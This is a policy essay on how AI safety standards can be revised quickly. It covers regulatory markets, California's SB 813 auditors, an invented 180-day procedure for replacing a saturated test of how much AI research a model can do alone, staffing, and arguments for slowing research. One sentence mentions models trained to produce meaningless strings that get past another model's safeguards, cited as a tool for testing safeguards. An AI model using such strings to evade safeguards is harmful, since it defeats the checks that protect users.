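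A code of practice can go into more detail because the companies that will use it help write it. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the EU's code, which came out ten weeks after its legal deadline. A new edition would bind only the companies that accept it, so the drafters cannot make it much stricter without losing signatories.

Standards bodies can publish a provisional text while experts still disagree. ISO calls this a publicly available specification, or PAS. A simple majority of the committee members who vote can approve one, and ISO must withdraw it or turn it into another kind of document within six years. In 2019, ISO published one for driver-assistance systems that work as designed but assess the road incorrectly, and replaced it with a full standard in 2022.

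An expiry date removes an outdated rule even if nobody acts. American law lets the government ban a drug for two years to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. In February 2018 it banned a class of fentanyl variants this way. Congress then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent only in July 2025. The expiry date forced legislators to revisit the question, but they took seven years to settle it. An expiry date can also remove a rule that still works, so drafters should state what applies afterwards.

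A duty tied to the state of the art needs no revision. Germany's Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear operators to take the precautions that current science and technology demand. The country's constitutional court upheld this wording in 1978, in a case about the Kalkar reactor, because fixed rules could have held safety back. Article 55 of the AI Act similarly requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". A company can hardly claim that a saturated test meets this requirement. But with so few frontier developers, the state of the art may be whatever those developers do, so they might all skip a difficult test without any of them falling short of it.

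### Private regulators with a public licence

With most of these tools, a public body or a committee still has to write the new text. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want licensed private regulators to write it instead, an idea they first proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In their view, governments are too slow to turn goals into technical requirements, while industry standards bodies have the expertise but end up making value judgements nobody elected them to make.

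In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which one and switch later. The regulator writes requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations. It can change its requirements at any time, as long as it still achieves the outcome. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

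Hadfield and Clark apply their approach to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A public group of experts would license only companies whose work justifies "high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists produce listed toxins. The experts would revise what counts as high confidence as they learned more, without a new law.

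Hadfield and Clark base their case on how little companies spend on tools for governing AI, compared with the billions they spend on making it more capable. They think that public engineers lack the incentives to invent such tools. Dean Ball's related proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds that AI agents may let small teams do far more regulatory work. He wants competing private bodies to find out how.

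The licence is supposed to stop private regulators from competing on leniency. They compete on price and efficiency, while the government holds all of them to the same outcome. This works for outcomes frequent enough to measure, such as road accidents or fraudulent transactions, but catastrophes are too rare. If lax regulation doubled each company's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, the government would still expect to wait about a century for the first one among five companies. It would have to judge the regulators by tests instead, and those tests also go out of date. In the biological weapons example, the public experts would therefore still have to keep up with the frontier.

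Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition among regulators may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. Frontier AI is close to this. If five developers split two, two and one among three regulators, a regulator that offends a client risks losing half its income or all of it. Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easy, but easy switching also makes a client's threat to leave more credible. Regulators licensed in several countries would have more clients, though probably not many more frontier developers.

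Hadfield and Clark also name two failures of private oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were shielded from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally oversaw them. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, American aviation officials had relied on badly underfunded oversight. They conclude that governments must pay for proper supervision, but expect supervision to be easier because an agency would watch five or ten regulators rather than 1,000 companies. That advantage disappears for frontier AI, where there may be no more companies than regulators.

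AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the main objection that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to demand good safeguards. It can also change its conditions at each renewal. But insurers base prices on past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. The largest losses could also exceed what an insurer can pay.

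A government could instead assign the private regulators at random and pay them from a central fund, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. This would remove most of the pressure to be lenient, but also the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better methods. That seems worthwhile when there are only a handful of frontier developers to regulate, since there would be little competition anyway.

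### What California adopted

California's SB 813 began as something close to a regulatory market. The law firm Pillsbury describes a 2025 version in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have given a developer a defence against certain lawsuits.

The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813*, it gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing these organizations, for example after a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report.

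California has adopted only part of the proposal. Private experts with public approval choose their own methods and can lose that approval. The law sets no safety outcomes, and no company has to hire one of these organisations, which cannot impose requirements or fines. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

The law has rules against capture. An organisation can take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The organisation must be independent of the company's management and report changes in its funding every year. These rules do not stop a company from choosing the most lenient organisation on the list, though the company gains less by doing so than it would have under the 2025 version.

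To keep standards current, the agency must review its criteria regularly and revise them to reflect technological developments and best practice. The organisations must also report their standards and methods every year. A legislature could use these reports to see which tests the experts had stopped using.

Other American governments are considering stronger versions. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut can approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot, and their certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them. The federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Supporters don't claim that private bodies are enough. Hadfield and Freedman write in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that there are some things only a government can do. Newsom called for "robust,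 national regulations" when he signed SB 813 and a second audit bill, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

### Replacing a saturated test in 180 days

In this invented example, a law requires frontier developers to use state-of-the-art methods to test how much AI research a new model can do alone. An agency's guidance names the accepted test, which has 200 tasks. If a model completes at least 60% of them, a person must approve every training run it starts. Two developers then report that their models scored 93% and 95%.

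| Step | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check the evidence | 1–14 | The agency confirms that models have saturated the test |
| Issue interim guidance | 15–30 | Companies stop relying on the old test |
| Build and calibrate a replacement | 15–90 | A draft test with a proposed threshold |
| Consult | 91–120 | Comments from companies, researchers and the public |
| Decide | 121–140 | Final text, with reasons |
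| Give notice | 141–180 | Developers prepare, and the new test takes effect |

The agency first has to find out whether the models are as capable as their scores suggest. An outside tester writes 40 new tasks of the same kind and runs both models on them. If the models complete about 94% of these too, the test is too easy. If they complete only 60%, they have probably seen the old tasks in training, and the agency needs new tasks rather than harder ones.

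The interim guidance closes the most dangerous gap by stating that the old test can no longer show that a model needs only the lighter safeguards. Until the replacement test is ready, companies must either apply the strictest safeguards in the guidance to any new model or have an outside evaluator show that these are unnecessary. The guidance expires on day 180. Because the law already requires state-of-the-art methods, the agency is only explaining an existing duty. An American agency that wanted to impose a new duty this quickly would have to show "good cause" for skipping public comment, and courts interpret that exception narrowly.

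The replacement test needs longer, messier tasks and a threshold equivalent to the old one. The agency can find that threshold by running older models on both tests. Suppose three of them scored 45%, 60% and 75% on the old test and score 6%, 15% and 28% on the new one. A threshold of 60% on the old test would then become 15% on the new one. If the agency also wants to be stricter, it should propose that separately and explain why, so that a political choice isn't mistaken for a technical correction.

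During the consultation, the agency publishes the kinds of task, the grading method and the calibration results, but not the questions. Thirty days is a short consultation, though the Commission normally allows only four weeks for comments on a draft delegated act. Suppose a university team shows from the sample tasks that the grader rejects some correct solutions. The agency fixes the grader, retests the older models and moves the threshold to 17%. It then publishes the final text with its answers to the main comments.

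Developers get 40 days' notice. The new test applies to any model that staff begin using after day 180, and companies have another 90 days to retest models already in use.

At METR's factor of 1.9, AI progresses as much during the six-month revision as it used to in about 11 months. But companies rely on a useless test for only the first 30 days, equivalent to less than two months of progress at the old rate. If the threshold were in the AI Act itself, the objection period in Article 97 would add three to six months and make the interim guidance even more important. The agency should also start building the next test before this one takes effect, because a test in reserve would remove most of the 76 days spent building one.

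### Staff, money and leadership

A revision like this might take eight people six months. The team would include test designers, engineers to run the models, a lawyer and someone to manage the consultation. The agency would still have to do its ordinary work of evaluating models and negotiating access.

IFP proposes 184 staff and at least $84 million a year for the American center, CAISSI. That is about $457,000 per person, including equipment and all other expenses. At the same cost per person, the center's budget of $10 million would support about 22 people. If they spent half their time on revisions, they could complete two or three a year, while 184 people could complete 23. Two or three a year might be enough for one well-maintained standard, but not for one whose tests and containment measures all need replacing within the same year.

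IFP calls $84 million a minimum and thinks managing a response to fully automated research would take much more. The America First Policy Institute has recommended $50–100 million. IFP considers the center's autonomy even more important. It wants the center to have direct access to a senior official at the White House or in the cabinet, and to place its own staff inside frontier companies.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked Collin Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall took over in April 2026 and resigned in July. A department official said that Fall's appointment had always been interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman then became acting head while remaining director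 of NIST. When he took over, the department had not said when it would appoint a permanent director (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*). An acting director can sign interim guidance, but is less able to defend it against a company that complains to the White House.

The Burns case also points to a recruitment problem. The people who best understand how frontier companies test models have usually worked for one. If that disqualifies them, the center will have to train its own experts, which could take years.

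AI can save some of this labour. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Consult sorted the comments into themes, and officials found the results very similar to their own sorting. Using such a tool would shorten the slowest part of the decision step. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Drafting is riskier, because a fluent draft can hide a mistake that reviewers would have avoided by writing the text themselves.

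Automated testing has a longer record. Hadfield and Clark mention models trained to produce strings of apparently meaningless characters that get past another model's safeguards. A standards body could use such tools to quickly check whether a required safeguard still holds. It should avoid using a company's model to write a test that will apply to that company, since the questions might leak and the test might be skewed towards tasks the model can already do.

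### The case against speed

Companies and courts need to know what the rules are. A developer might spend four months preparing for one test and learn in the last week that another has replaced it. Notice periods and dated versions help, as does a rule that nobody can be punished for following the version in force at the time. Regulators can also be patient at first. The AI Office said that, for the first year of the EU's code, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. An agency could publish ordinary changes only twice a year and reserve the fast procedure for cases where a safeguard has failed.

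Fast procedures favour groups that already have staff watching the agency. Hadfield and Clark cite research finding that industry groups supplied 60–65% of the responses to draft American accounting standards. A 30-day consultation on an AI test would probably attract an even narrower group. They propose that governments set the goals and experts change only the methods. This is sensible, but methods often contain value judgements too, as with China's refusal rates. The EU pays organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses to take part in standardisation. SB 813 requires working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but lets the agency decide whether to consult consumer and labour groups.

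Each revision imposes a fixed cost, which weighs more heavily on smaller firms. If adapting to a new test costs $200,000, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of that revenue, and one with $5 million spends 4%. Legislators usually respond by tiering requirements by company size. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the FRONTIER Act would require all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Larger developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and only the very largest would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have already done for similar requirements. Tiers based on size leave a gap, because a small company could build a dangerous model.

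Finally, a rushed revision is more likely to contain mistakes. In 1991, after a series of attacks by dogs, the British Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in under two months. The Act required courts to order the destruction of certain dogs whose owners had broken its rules, even if the dogs were not dangerous. Parliament gave the courts more discretion six years later. An AI standard could go wrong in the same way, for example by requiring a safeguard that stops agents from downloading security updates. A trial at two or three companies may reveal such an error before the standard takes effect, and an expiry date limits how long the error lasts.

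A standards body that refuses to act quickly still faces this danger, because a crisis can force it to rush. IFP warns that if serious harms appear before governments have prepared, public pressure may produce crude measures such as a ban on AI data centres. A body that has practised its fast procedure on a saturated test is less likely to improvise badly.

### Slowing research until standards catch up

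A government could slow the research instead of speeding up the standard. The frontier-company employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, not for an immediate one. IFP notes that the letter gives no detailed justification for its claims that full automation is close and dangerous. IFP finds evidence that it is close but considers the danger hard to measure.

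Under IFP's conditional plan, companies would shift resources away from the riskiest automated research only after they exceeded a risk threshold, so capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. IFP wants any policy on automated research to target only serious and irreversible harms and to avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would delay the economic growth and new cures that more capable AI could bring. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in March 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng replied that a pause was realistic only if governments imposed it. He thought having governments stop a technology they didn't understand would be bad innovation policy and set a terrible precedent. Others argued that chips and ideas would pile up during a pause, so progress would jump when it ended.

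The most common objection concerns China. IFP accepts that the United States could enforce limits at home through ordinary legal action, and that doing so might leave American companies behind Chinese ones. An international agreement would need a way to detect cheating, and IFP thinks a reliable method probably requires technology that doesn't exist yet. It therefore proposes that government and industry build prototypes, including a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify.

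How long the United States could delay without losing its lead depends largely on chips. Transformer reports leaked remarks in which Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. This suggests that a delay of a few months would not give China the lead. But the remarks concern only one company, and another Chinese developer had just released a model that came close to the American frontier.

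Slowing all research is a drastic way to deal with an outdated standard. During the six-month revision above, every frontier developer would have to return to its old pace of progress because of one saturated test. The interim guidance in that example is much less burdensome because it restricts only what companies do with new models while nobody can test them properly. It also gives those companies a reason to help finish the replacement. A broader slowdown becomes easier to defend if several safeguards fail at once, or if new models make replacements outdated faster than the agency can write them.
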